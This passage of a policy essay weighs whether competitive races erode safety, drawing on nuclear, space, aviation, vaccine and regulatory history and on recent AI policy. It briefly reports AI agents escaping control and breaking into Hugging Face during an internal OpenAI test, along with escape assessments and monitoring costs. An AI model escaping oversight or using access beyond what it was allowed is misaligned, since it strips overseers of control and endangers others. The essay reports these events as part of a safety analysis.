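The events of 2026 fit these predictions only in part. Thorbecke, writing about China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Several Chinese companies have since done more. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for severe risks, and DeepSeek paid for an independent assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. These steps probably took little time, but they concern the kind of disaster that a race would be expected to make companies neglect. Moonshot's decision to weaken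 its model's hacking skills is even harder to explain by competition alone.

OpenAI's pauses also go against the prediction, because the company accepted delay while its rivals kept working. But both pauses followed an escape, and the first came after a publicly known break-in. A harder test is whether a developer in a close race will stop for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. OpenAI's hold on its largest training run comes closest to this, because the company was waiting to go ahead until it had evidence that the model would behave well.

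## What past technology races did to safety

OpenAI's pauses are recent, and nobody knows how the AI race will turn out. Older technology races are over, and we know a good deal about how people behaved in them from inquiries, archives and the work of historians. For each race, it helps to know what the two sides expected to gain, how far apart they thought they were, which precautions they dropped, and how similar programmes fared without a rival.

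### The wartime atomic bomb

Few races have had a larger payoff gap than the race to build the atomic bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes the memorandum that launched the British project in 1940. In it, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that no shelter could protect people from a German atomic bomb. They thought the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar weapon.

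The Allies had reason to fear that they were behind Germany, although Germany never built a working reactor. A German chemist, Otto Hahn, had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had a secret project by the following spring. The American project made little progress in its first three years, then spent $1.8 billion in the next three, more than a hundred times as much as before.

The physicists did stop to check the worst danger they could think of. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the work, recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. In the terms of the race models, he gave more weight to the shared risk than to the payoff gap. But he never had to act on this preference,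 because further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the disaster was impossible.

Accounts differ on when physicists checked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In a story published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, they did the calculations only after the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. But Hans Bethe, who was in the original group, remembered Teller raising the question at Berkeley. According to *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense". The confusion may come from a full written report that Teller and two colleagues finished in 1946, four years after the first calculations.

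Ord is less comfortable than Bethe was with the 1942 check on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Secrecy ruled out any external review, and the physicists badly wanted the bomb to work. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield five megatons, but it yielded three times that because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. They had spent longer on their calculation than the 1942 group had and knew more about such reactions.

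In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to completing a bomb, so fear of Germany cannot explain what the Manhattan Project did after that. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the work did not slow down. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, set the Trinity test for 16 July 1945 so that President Truman would have the result for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, although the project's meteorologist had recommended other dates. Groves did not evacuate the nearby ranches in advance, and fallout reached some of them.

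Two accidents at the Los Alamos laboratory are even harder to blame on a race. Harry Daghlian in August 1945 and Louis Slotin in May 1946 received fatal doses of radiation while handling the same plutonium core. Japan had announced its surrender before the first accident, and no other country was close to having a bomb.

Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. Ord still thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew at the time, although signs of the American work slightly sped up the German project.

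### Mayak: catching up with a real leader

After the war the Soviet Union really was behind, and it could no longer be first because the United States had used the bomb in August 1945. Stalin wanted to end the American monopoly as soon as possible. The pressure therefore came from the disadvantage of each extra year in second place, which is slightly different from a gap in payoffs between finishing first and finishing second.

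Soviet engineers started their first plutonium reactor at Mayak, in the Urals, in June 1948, and the country tested a bomb in August 1949. The historian Brown's *Empire of Calamity* says that managers at Mayak cut corners on training, buildings, worker safety and radiation monitoring. Brown links this to both the rush to end the American nuclear monopoly and a small budget. Security officials made matters worse by not letting workers know how dangerous the materials were.

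The plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which people downstream used for drinking water and fishing. It released over 100 petabecquerels of radioactivity between 1949 and 1956, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009). The authorities moved about 7,500 people away from the river between 1953 and 1961. By then, average doses in their villages had reached between 35 and 1,700 millisieverts. The international limit for people who work with radiation is an average of 20 millisieverts a year.

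The dates complicate the link to the race for the first bomb. About 98% of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb. Competition may still have mattered, because the country had far fewer weapons than the United States.

In September 1957, a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak. It released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity, and a tenth of that drifted away in a plume about 300 kilometres long. The authorities evacuated about 10,200 people. In the three nearest villages, the average dose to the bone marrow was 570 millisieverts.

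Workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, received much larger radiation doses than those at Hanford, the main American one, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, a study of how to estimate their cancer risks. This fits the theory that a country behind in a race takes greater risks than the leader. But the two countries also differed in wealth, secrecy and how freely workers could complain, and the study attributes the exposure to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials.

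Conditions at Mayak improved while the arms race continued. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* reports that the average gamma-ray dose was about 300 millisieverts in 1951 and fell sharply over the next decade. The improvement was uneven. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* reports that workers had no respirators until 1958. In recent decades the average annual dose has been below about 5 millisieverts. The Soviet Union was building many more bombs in the 1960s than in 1951, so competition did not rule out better protection.

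### Windscale: hurrying to impress an ally

Britain built its plutonium reactors, the two Windscale piles, after a 1946 American law ended wartime nuclear cooperation. Britain had no hope of building the first bomb, but its leaders wanted one for security and status, and they hoped it would persuade Washington to cooperate again.

Hurry affected some decisions at Windscale. In 1950, staff needed to trim metal from the fins of the fuel cartridges to make the first pile work better, and they did it on site because the timetable left no time to send the cartridges back to the factory (Lowry, 2017). But the choice to cool the piles with air, which later fed the fire, was partly a precaution. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) explains that a water-cooled reactor could have required a large evacuation zone if the water stopped, and Britain lacked the space.

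The project also added filters as a precaution after John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's nuclear research laboratory, insisted on them. The chimneys were already well under construction, so builders had to put the filters at the top. Engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies".

On 10 October 1957, operators at Windscale discovered that the first reactor was on fire. They had been heating its graphite to release energy that builds up under radiation, a process that engineers still understood poorly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the designers had not known about this build-up, and the reactor had too few instruments to control the process. The operators' only written guidance was a memo of less than a hundred words. The filters caught some of the radioactivity, but enough iodine escaped for the authorities to ban milk from an area of 500 square kilometres. Later estimates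 put the number of resulting cancer cases at up to about 240.

The official inquiry into the accident, led by William Penney, found that operators had heated the reactor a second time too soon and too fast. According to Sun, Penney held the Windscale team primarily responsible. But Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's atomic energy authority, concluded decades later that the accident "had become inevitable" and that the government had blamed the operators unfairly.

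By 1957, Britain was hurrying to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could stop it, and the Windscale reactors were making materials for the weapons programme. The deadline came from diplomacy, and no rival was about to take Britain's place, so Windscale is better evidence about the effects of haste than about the effects of a payoff gap.

Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept Penney's full report on the Windscale fire secret, partly because he feared its effect on a new nuclear agreement with the United States. The report stayed secret until 1988, and the Soviet Union did not admit to the Mayak explosion until 1989, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. Engineers elsewhere therefore waited three decades for the full details of either accident.

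Britain closed both piles after the fire and set up an independent nuclear inspectorate in 1960. Reactor accidents also happened outside the weapons race. Canada was not building a bomb, but in December 1952 operators' mistakes and faulty control rods badly damaged a research reactor at Chalk River.

### The race to the Moon

In the Moon race, the prize was prestige, and second place was worth very little. In 1961, President Kennedy promised a landing before the end of the decade. After the United States succeeded in July 1969, the Soviet Union gave up its own landing plans and denied for two decades that it had had any.

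The United States and the Soviet Union both lost crews in 1967. On 27 January, a fire killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a ground test of the Apollo 1 spacecraft. The cabin held a lot of flammable material and was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire crew was standing by.

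In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences blamed the fire on overconfidence. NASA had used pure oxygen safely for years, and its staff believed they had removed everything that could start a fire. Engineers chose the slow hatch because they feared a quick one might open by accident in space. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, mentions a book that accused the agency of putting speed above safety, but finds "plenty of evidence that meeting schedules was not the whole story".

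One piece of testimony does point to the schedule. James Webb, NASA's head, told the senators that some of the improvements made after the fire used knowledge the agency already had. NASA had left them out because it "could not incorporate [them] without major change in the whole schedule". One example he gave was removing flammable material, which the committee considered the most important change.

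Schedule pressure was distinct from the race, though, because the deadline came from Kennedy's promise and NASA would have felt it even if the Soviet programme had collapsed. The committee valued a target date as a way to manage a huge project. Two senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that missing the date for the sake of safety would not be a disaster.

Fires in pure oxygen also killed people who weren't working to a Moon deadline. Within days of the Apollo fire, one killed two airmen in a test chamber at an Air Force base in Texas.

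The Soviet case looks more like a risk taken by the country that was behind. By early 1967, no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the United States had flown ten two-man crews. All three uncrewed test launches of the new Soyuz spacecraft had gone wrong. Soviet leaders approved a flight with a cosmonaut anyway, and Vladimir Komarov died on 24 April when his parachutes failed. Historians usually blame political pressure for a success as well as the faulty parachutes, but we cannot know from the archives whether the Soviets would have waited if the American lead had been smaller.

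Both sides then slowed down. NASA delayed its first crewed Apollo flight by well over a year, created an office of flight safety, fitted a hatch that opened quickly and strictly limited flammable material in the cabin. It accepted this delay even though NZPA-Reuter's *Apollo Disaster* reported in April 1967 that the defects "may have cost the United States first place". NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board wrote in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that safety and success both depended on a reliable spacecraft.

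NASA continued to take risks. In August 1968, it began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, on only the third flight of the Saturn V rocket and the first with a crew. The mission succeeded, though the rocket's second flight had suffered serious engine trouble. The plan filled a gap in the schedule left by the late lunar lander, but American intelligence had also warned that the Soviet Union might send a crew around the Moon first.

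Later spaceflight comes closest to showing how safety fares without a rival. The space shuttle was not part of a race, yet investigators found that schedule pressure had contributed to the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, which killed seven people each. Before the *Columbia* accident, managers were trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a part of the International Space Station, a project in which Russia was a partner.

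### Bombers and missiles that did not exist

Before the "missile gap" panic, when the United States feared it was far behind the Soviet Union but was well ahead, it had also overestimated Soviet bomber production. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same few bombers past foreign observers more than once. American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union could have as many as 800 long-range bombers by 1960. It built fewer than 200, but by then the United States had greatly expanded its own bomber force.

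These mistakes affected safety as well as spending. The US Air Force feared that a surprise missile attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it kept some in the air with nuclear weapons on board. One broke up over North Carolina in January 1961, killing three of the crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs. Another collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain in 1966, killing seven airmen and scattering plutonium near the village of Palomares. The armed flights ended only after another bomber crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

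American satellites had shown by September 1961 that the missile gap did not exist. The flights continued for more than six more years, and so did the missile build-up. In some models, better information about a rival can make a race safer, but here it did not end programmes that already had budgets, bases and supporters.

The Soviet Union, which really was behind in missiles, had a far deadlier accident. In October 1960, its engineers were hurrying to launch a new long-range missile, the R-16, before the November anniversary of the revolution. When a fault appeared, they worked on the rocket while it was full of fuel, because draining it would have caused a long delay. An engine ignited, and the explosion killed the commander of the missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, and at least 70 others. This is probably the clearest case of a country that was behind in a race skipping a basic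 precaution to save time.

Rivals sometimes helped each other to be safe. The usual example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In December 1962, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Soviet officials would adopt the idea. The example is weaker than people often suggest, because there is little public evidence that Washington gave Moscow working designs. Still, sharing even the idea made sense, since a lock on Soviet weapons would reduce the chance of an unauthorised attack on the United States without helping the Soviet Union win the arms race.

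### Airliners: when customers could leave

Makers of jet airliners competed for sales, as AI companies do, so they are a closer comparison than the bomb projects. The Comet, built by Britain's de Havilland, carried the first jet passengers in May 1952, more than six years before the Boeing 707 entered service. De Havilland hoped to win a large share of the world market before American firms could respond.

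Two de Havilland Comet jet airliners broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, killing 35 people in January and 21 in April. A public inquiry traced the accidents to metal fatigue caused by repeated changes in cabin pressure. De Havilland had tested a cabin through about 18,000 pressure cycles, but the two aircraft failed after about 1,290 and 900 flights. The test cabin lasted longer because engineers had first put it under unusually high pressure, which accidentally strengthened the metal. The inquiry found that the company had followed the best practice of its day, and did not blame haste.

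BOAC's decision to resume Comet flights is more troubling. The airline stopped them after the January accident, then restarted them in March with dozens of modifications, although nobody knew the cause. Another Comet crashed 16 days later. Revenue and national pride were at stake, but the inquiry found that nobody deserved blame for the decision.

De Havilland lost most of its lead while it redesigned the Comet to fix a fault it had missed. The new version began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, only three weeks before the 707, and Boeing went on to sell many times more aircraft. The 707 was also larger, so safety does not explain all of the result. But American engineers had learned from the findings that the British government published, and being first earned de Havilland much less than it had expected.

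The race to build a supersonic airliner allows a rare comparison of two rivals with the same goal. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before the British and French Concorde. In June 1973, a Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show, killing six crew and eight people on the ground. Investigators never established a definite cause. The Tu-144 began carrying passengers in November 1977 and stopped seven months later, soon after a crash on a test flight killed two crew members.

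Concorde's makers flew it for more than 5,000 hours before it carried passengers in January 1976, and it had no fatal accident for 24 years. The difference between its record and the Tu-144's suggests that institutions matter a good deal. Concorde had to satisfy regulators in several countries and airlines that could refuse to buy it, while the Soviet government owned both the Tu-144's manufacturer and its airline. In July 2000, a burst tyre started a fire on a Concorde, which crashed, killing 113 people. By then, its competition with the Tu-144 had been over for two decades, and its operators had already seen dozens of burst tyres.

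### Haste or the payoff gap?

Most of these cases show that people in a hurry drop precautions. To show that the payoff gap caused this, we would need to know what they would have done if second place had been worth more. The best clues come from moments when the expected prize changed.

Two such moments support the argument. In 1970, after winning the race to the Moon, NASA cancelled three planned landings, mainly to save money, but also because some of its managers thought further landings were no longer worth the danger. In 1971, Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner. Supporters warned that Concorde and the Tu-144 would capture the market, but many senators doubted the market would be large and worried about noise and pollution. They were right about sales, since airlines flew only 14 Concordes.

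The Manhattan Project did not slow down when the German threat disappeared, and American bombers kept flying with nuclear weapons after the missile gap disappeared. In both cases, officials had found new reasons for haste or simply carried on. A government that entered an AI race because of a large payoff gap might likewise stay in it after the gap shrank.

Mayak, Soyuz 1 and the R-16 explosion moderately support the narrower theory that a country takes more risks when it is behind. But all three were Soviet, so we cannot separate the effect of being behind from the effects of secrecy and weak regulators.

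The choice of cases is also a problem, because writers tend to remember races that produced a disaster. A fair test would also count races without accidents, as well as accidents and safe projects that happened without a race. It would include the 2020 race to develop a Covid vaccine. Russia approved its vaccine that August after early trials on 76 people, while nine Western companies publicly promised not to seek approval until they had results from large trials. Adding a few cases like this could considerably change the overall conclusion.

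The prizes also differed from those that economists expect from AI. Governments built bombs for security and went to the Moon for prestige. They had no customers to lose over accidents, and they could hide those at Mayak for decades. Only the airliner makers depended mainly on sales. If the gains from AI are mostly commercial, the Comet may be a better guide than the Manhattan Project, but only for failures that customers can see.

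## Whether states loosen rules to compete in other industries

Races like the one to the Moon are rare, so there are few to learn from. But governments compete for factories, banks and investment all the time, and economists have spent decades measuring whether governments weaken their rules to attract them.

In a regulatory race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules or stop enforcing them to attract or keep business, because rivals have done so or might. If they all do it, none gains an advantage, and they end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

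Evidence of a race to the bottom has to show that one country loosened its rules because another did. Two countries may loosen their rules at the same time because both are in recession, or because both have elected governments that dislike regulation. The pattern should also be lopsided, since countries that follow each other in tightening rules as readily as in loosening them are not racing to the bottom. In a race to the bottom, a country with stricter rules than its rivals loosens them, while a country with laxer rules feels no pressure to tighten.

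Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. They argue that a regulatory race happens only if firms move across borders to escape regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They found that these two conditions are rarely both met. Domestic politics usually leads to a patchwork of rules. When rules become more alike, it is more often because governments agreed on a common standard or imitated one another than because of a race.

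Strict rules can spread too. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set tight limits on car exhaust, and carmakers met them to sell cars there. Once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere, and some reason to support them if their competitors were not ready to meet them. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an introduction to essays that grew out of Vogel's book, reports that nearly all scholars who have studied the question dispute the popular belief that global competition drives standards down.

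The California effect also has limits. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined pollution-control spending in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on the other states. A likely reason is that a car sold in California has to meet the state's exhaust limits wherever it was built, but a factory in Ohio can sell furniture to Californians without meeting California's smokestack rules.

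### Do polluting industries move?

The pollution haven effect is the movement of polluting production to places with weaker rules. Early studies often failed to find it, and a few found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters.

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, showed how such results could arise even if regulation was driving production abroad. Suppose an industry has a clean branch and a dirty branch, and strict rules push the dirty one abroad. Imports rise, but the remaining firms' average pollution-control costs fall. A researcher would then see low costs alongside high imports, and might conclude that regulation had no effect.

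To avoid this problem, Levinson and Taylor followed about 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986 and compared changes in their pollution-control costs with changes in trade with Canada and Mexico. They also predicted each industry's costs from conditions in the states where it was located, such as incomes and pollution from other industries, so that changes in trade could not distort the measure.

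For the average industry, pollution costs roughly doubled, rising by 0.64% of value added. Levinson and Taylor estimate that this increased annual net imports by $14 million from Mexico and $79 million from Canada. That is about 9% of the growth in two-way trade with Mexico and 13% of the growth with Canada. Their method failed one standard statistical check, so the exact sizes are uncertain. A simpler method using the industries' actual costs gave a smaller effect.

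Ederington and Levinson help explain why the effect is hard to see in most industries. Pollution control is usually a small part of total costs, and the industries where it costs most tend to be the hardest to move. A steelworks or refinery can't easily leave its port, its suppliers and billions of dollars of equipment. After accounting for this, they found a significant effect in polluting industries that could move.

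*Environmental regulation and FDI* (Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix, 2026) examines 79,696 foreign investment projects in manufacturing between 2003 and 2018. It uses business executives' opinions of each country's environmental rules and enforcement to measure how strict the country was. Overall, it finds that strictness had no significant effect on foreign investment.

In dirty industries, by contrast, when a rich country's rules became 10% stricter on this measure, its firms bought about 16% more companies in poorer countries. They also built about 7.5% more new plants there, although that estimate is less certain. For the United States, this would mean nearly six purchases on top of an average of 36, and about five new plants on top of an average of 72.

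But the poorer countries with the weakest rules did not attract significantly more of this investment than other poor countries. In clean industries, stricter rules seemed to attract new plants from other poor countries. A poor country that relaxed its rules to undercut its neighbours might therefore get more pollution without attracting more factories.

### Do American states follow each other down?

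Studies of trade and investment show whether firms respond to rules, but not whether governments change their rules in response to rivals. American states are a good place to look for this because federal law sets minimum standards for pollution, but state agencies do most of the inspecting and punishing. A state can send out fewer inspectors without changing the law.

*Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) describes a survey in which almost half of senior state environmental officials believed that companies considered enforcement important when choosing where to build. Even if that belief were wrong, it could lead states to loosen enforcement to compete for business.

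In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), Konisky studied how states enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly adjusted their enforcement in response to the states they competed with for investment. They responded to stricter rivals as well as laxer ones, whereas in a race to the bottom they would respond only to laxer ones.

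Other researchers have found different patterns. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface-mining rules when it was stricter than their rivals', but not when it was laxer. Fredriksson and Millimet, in a study Konisky reviews, found the reverse for pollution costs, with states following stricter rivals and ignoring laxer ones.

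Konisky tested whether states with small, slow-growing, polluting or mobile economies responded more to competition, since they might be more vulnerable to it. Only size seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest. In several cases, the only states that responded were the ones he had expected to be least vulnerable.

The strongest recent evidence for a race to loosen rules comes from *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021), a study of laws that forbid a state's agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods found that economic competition helped these laws spread between neighbouring states and among states with similar economies. However, states that pass these laws must still meet the federal minimum, while rival countries have no common government to set one.

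### Labour rights in poorer countries

In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), Davies and Vadlamannati examined 135 countries over 17 years and found that when labour standards fell elsewhere, a country tended to lower its own. The effect was strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

An earlier version, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), gives detailed estimates for 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. The researchers used an index of workers' rights to form unions, bargain and strike, which counts 37 kinds of violation. They compared each country's score with the average of all the others, giving larger economies more weight. If every other country's score fell by 1 point, a country's own score fell by 0.41 points.

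A response of this size makes a decline worse but does not push every country's score to zero. Suppose something lowers every country's score by 1 point. Each country then lowers its own score by another 0.41 points in response, then by 0.41 times that, and so on. The total fall is 1/(1 − 0.41), or about 1.7 points, leaving out any effects that carry over from one year to the next. A single country has much less influence. If it makes up a tenth of the economic weight in another country's average, a 1-point cut lowers the other country's score by only about 0.04 points.

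Countries competed mainly by failing to enforce their labour laws, so a comparison of the laws alone would miss much of the competition. The evidence that countries weakened the laws themselves was less consistent. Ratifying international labour conventions was associated with better laws but worse practice.

Davies and Vadlamannati may have overestimated how much countries respond to each other. Researchers usually remove shocks that hit every country at once by giving each year its own baseline. When Davies and Vadlamannati did this, the estimated response became strongly negative. They say this is partly because each country is compared with an average that leaves it out, so in any one year a country with strong rights faces a slightly lower average than a country with weak rights. That explanation is reasonable, but their main estimate of 0.41 allows only for a steady trend over time,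 so a sudden shared shock such as a debt crisis could account for some of it.

The effect of competition may also depend on how similar the competing countries' workers are. Im and McLaren (2023), in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, model countries that compete for work from international companies. In their model, trade makes workers richer, and richer workers want better conditions, so standards are higher than they would be without trade. But standards fall when another country with very similar workers joins the world economy, because employers can easily replace one country's workers with the other's. If the newcomer's workers are very different, standards improve.

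Buyers can sometimes push for stricter safety standards. In 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Im and McLaren cite a report that some Western companies moved their orders to other Asian countries when Bangladesh began to enforce its safety rules more strictly. But more than 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement to have independent inspectors check their suppliers' factories. This let the brands apply a standard to how clothes were made, which customs officers cannot check by inspecting the finished clothes.

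### Banks in London and New York

Financial trading can move abroad more easily than a factory can. In 1999, senior American regulators warned that legal uncertainty could drive derivatives trading out of the country. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In 2000, Congress exempted most privately negotiated ones from regulation.

London was New York's main rival. Britain's financial regulator had a legal duty to consider the country's competitive position, and ministers praised its "light touch". The United States tightened its accounting rules in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. In January 2007, the consultancy McKinsey warned in a report for New York's mayor and one of its senators that the city was losing business to London, and recommended lighter regulation. Later that year, American regulators made audits of companies' internal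 controls less burdensome. They also stopped requiring foreign companies that used international accounting standards to convert their results to American standards.

The United States, which had the stricter rules, loosened them, as expected in a race to the bottom. But competition with London was not the only reason, since American companies had also complained about the cost of audits. Competition with London also did not explain the reckless mortgage lending in the United States that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

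The crisis did show that weak financial rules in one country can harm another. The American insurer AIG ran much of its derivatives business from an office in London. When those derivatives threatened to bankrupt the company, the American government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it.

Governments had already tried to set a common minimum for banks. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. American banks objected that their Japanese competitors could operate with less. In 1987, the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard, and banks from countries that refused to adopt it risked being shut out of both markets. Japan joined them, and the Basel Accord of 1988 required international banks in 12 countries to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets.

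The accord shows that two countries with valuable markets can turn a race to loosen rules into a shared minimum standard, but also that participants can weaken that standard. Japanese banks, for example, won permission to count part of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital. Banks also learned to favour assets that the rules treated as safer than they were, and the accord did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

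Britain removed its regulator's duty to consider competitiveness after the 2008 financial crisis, then brought back a version of it in 2023. Regulators must now support the competitiveness and growth of the British economy as a secondary objective, behind goals such as keeping banks safe. In January 2025, the Bank of England's regulatory arm postponed the latest Basel rules by a year, to January 2027. It said it wanted to know what the United States would do, and mentioned competitiveness and growth. Researchers usually have to infer such motives from statistics, but here the regulator stated them. However, it only delayed the rules, and the secondary objective requires regulators to take international standards into account.

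### The vaccine that other regulators did not copy

In August 2020, Russia approved a Covid vaccine before testing it in large trials and named it Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that beat the Americans into space. China had already approved a vaccine for its armed forces that June, also before large trials. An early vaccine promised prestige, exports and a quicker end to lockdowns, so other governments had strong reasons to hurry too.

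The main Western regulators still waited for large trials. In October, the US Food and Drug Administration asked companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after their final dose, despite objections from the White House. Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December after a trial with more than 40,000 participants, and the United States followed nine days later. British officials had saved time by reviewing data as it arrived.

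Russia's early approval of the vaccine partly succeeded. Results from a large trial, published in February 2021, put the vaccine's effectiveness at about 92%, although outside scientists questioned the data. But the European Union never approved it, and by the middle of 2021 fewer than one in five Russians had received two doses, even though the vaccine was widely available. Many Russians distrusted vaccines in general, so the early approval was probably only part of the reason so few were vaccinated.

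### What separates the cases, and where AI fits

These cases differ in where the harm falls, whether business can move, whether a large market can enforce its rules, and how much it costs to comply.

| Case | Who is harmed by weak rules | Can business move? | Can a large market enforce its rules abroad? | Cost of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | Mostly people at home | Factories can, but customers stay | Yes, by banning dirty cars | Moderate | Strict rules spread |
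| Factory pollution | People at home and downwind | In some industries | Rarely | Small in most industries | Mixed evidence |
| Labour rights | Workers at home | Often | Only if buyers send inspectors | Large where wages are the main cost | Some countries followed each other down |
| Banking | People at home and abroad | Easily | Yes, by refusing foreign banks entry | Large | Some loosening, then a shared minimum |
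| Covid vaccines | Patients at home | Companies chose where to apply first | Yes, by refusing approval | A large trial and months of delay | Most major regulators waited |

States do not always keep rules strict when weak rules would harm their own people. Weak labour rules, for example, mostly hurt a country's own workers, who may have little political power. Regulators also had more reason to be careful with vaccines because millions of healthy people would receive them and would soon know whom to blame for serious side effects. Frontier AI is closer to banking, because its worst failures could cross borders.

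One reason economists rarely find races to the bottom is that firms rarely move to escape regulation. This offers little reassurance about AI, because the American government fears that Chinese developers will get ahead, not that OpenAI will move to Shanghai. Chinese developers could get ahead even if every company stayed where it was. A race between the two countries therefore doesn't require mobile firms, the first of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions, but only governments that set their rules with a rival in mind. Mobility matters more between friendly countries, where a company could move some of its researchers or rent a data centre across the border.

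The number of rivals also matters. In the labour study, one country's cuts had little influence because governments were responding to more than a hundred others. A government that watches a single rival would give that rival all the weight. The figure of 0.41 comes from labour rights in poorer countries and does not show how strongly the United States or China would respond, but each would be responding to only one rival.

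A government could use access to a large market to enforce some AI rules, such as requiring every model sold there to pass a safety test, as California did with cars. Such a test would be less useful against dangers that arise before a model is on sale. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule about finished products would not have covered them. A government would need something closer to the inspections in Bangladesh's factories to enforce rules on training and testing. It would also need a market that the developer wanted to enter. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so the Chinese government cannot influence them by threatening to shut them out. Open-weight models are hard to exclude from any country.

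Compliance may also cost AI developers more than it costs most polluting industries. By 1986, pollution control cost the average industry in Levinson and Taylor's study a little over 1% of value added. OpenAI's monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it checks. The two percentages measure different things, since value added includes wages and profits, but the gap is wide enough that the weak effects found for pollution may not apply to AI. Delay could matter even more than money, because a factory that opens a month late loses a month of sales, while an AI developer in a close race might lose first place.

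## How governments have weighed AI safety against competitiveness

Since January 2025, the United States has scrapped a federal safety rule for the largest AI models, the European Union has postponed parts of its AI law, and Britain has delayed a promised AI bill. All three governments said they wanted to help their AI industries compete.

According to the racing argument, the payoff gap will lead governments to drop precautions against shared risks, not to loosen rules in general. A government that relaxes its rules on hiring software to reduce paperwork for small firms isn't racing, even if its ministers say it is.

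### The United States: one order out, state laws in

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies that trained the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in a new order titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, he told agencies to undo any earlier measures that hindered American dominance in AI.

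Six months before Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform. The passage complained about lost innovation and "Radical Leftwing" ideas, and didn't mention China. So although Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released the model that alarmed American investors, the timing had little to do with China catching up.

The White House explicitly linked AI policy to competition with rivals in July 2025, when it published an action plan called *Winning the Race*. Most of the plan's 90 or so measures were meant to speed up AI development, data centre construction and exports. But it also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

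Trump's allies also tried to stop states from regulating AI. They added a ten-year freeze on state AI laws to a budget bill, arguing that 50 sets of rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. In December 2025 Trump tried again with an executive order, which set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from some of them. He again cited the race with America's adversaries as a reason. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress intervened.

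Two of those laws cover the most powerful models. California's, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in the same month as Trump's order. California's law is less strict than a bill its governor vetoed in 2024, but it still gave the state more regulation than before.

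### The slowdown debate of September 2026

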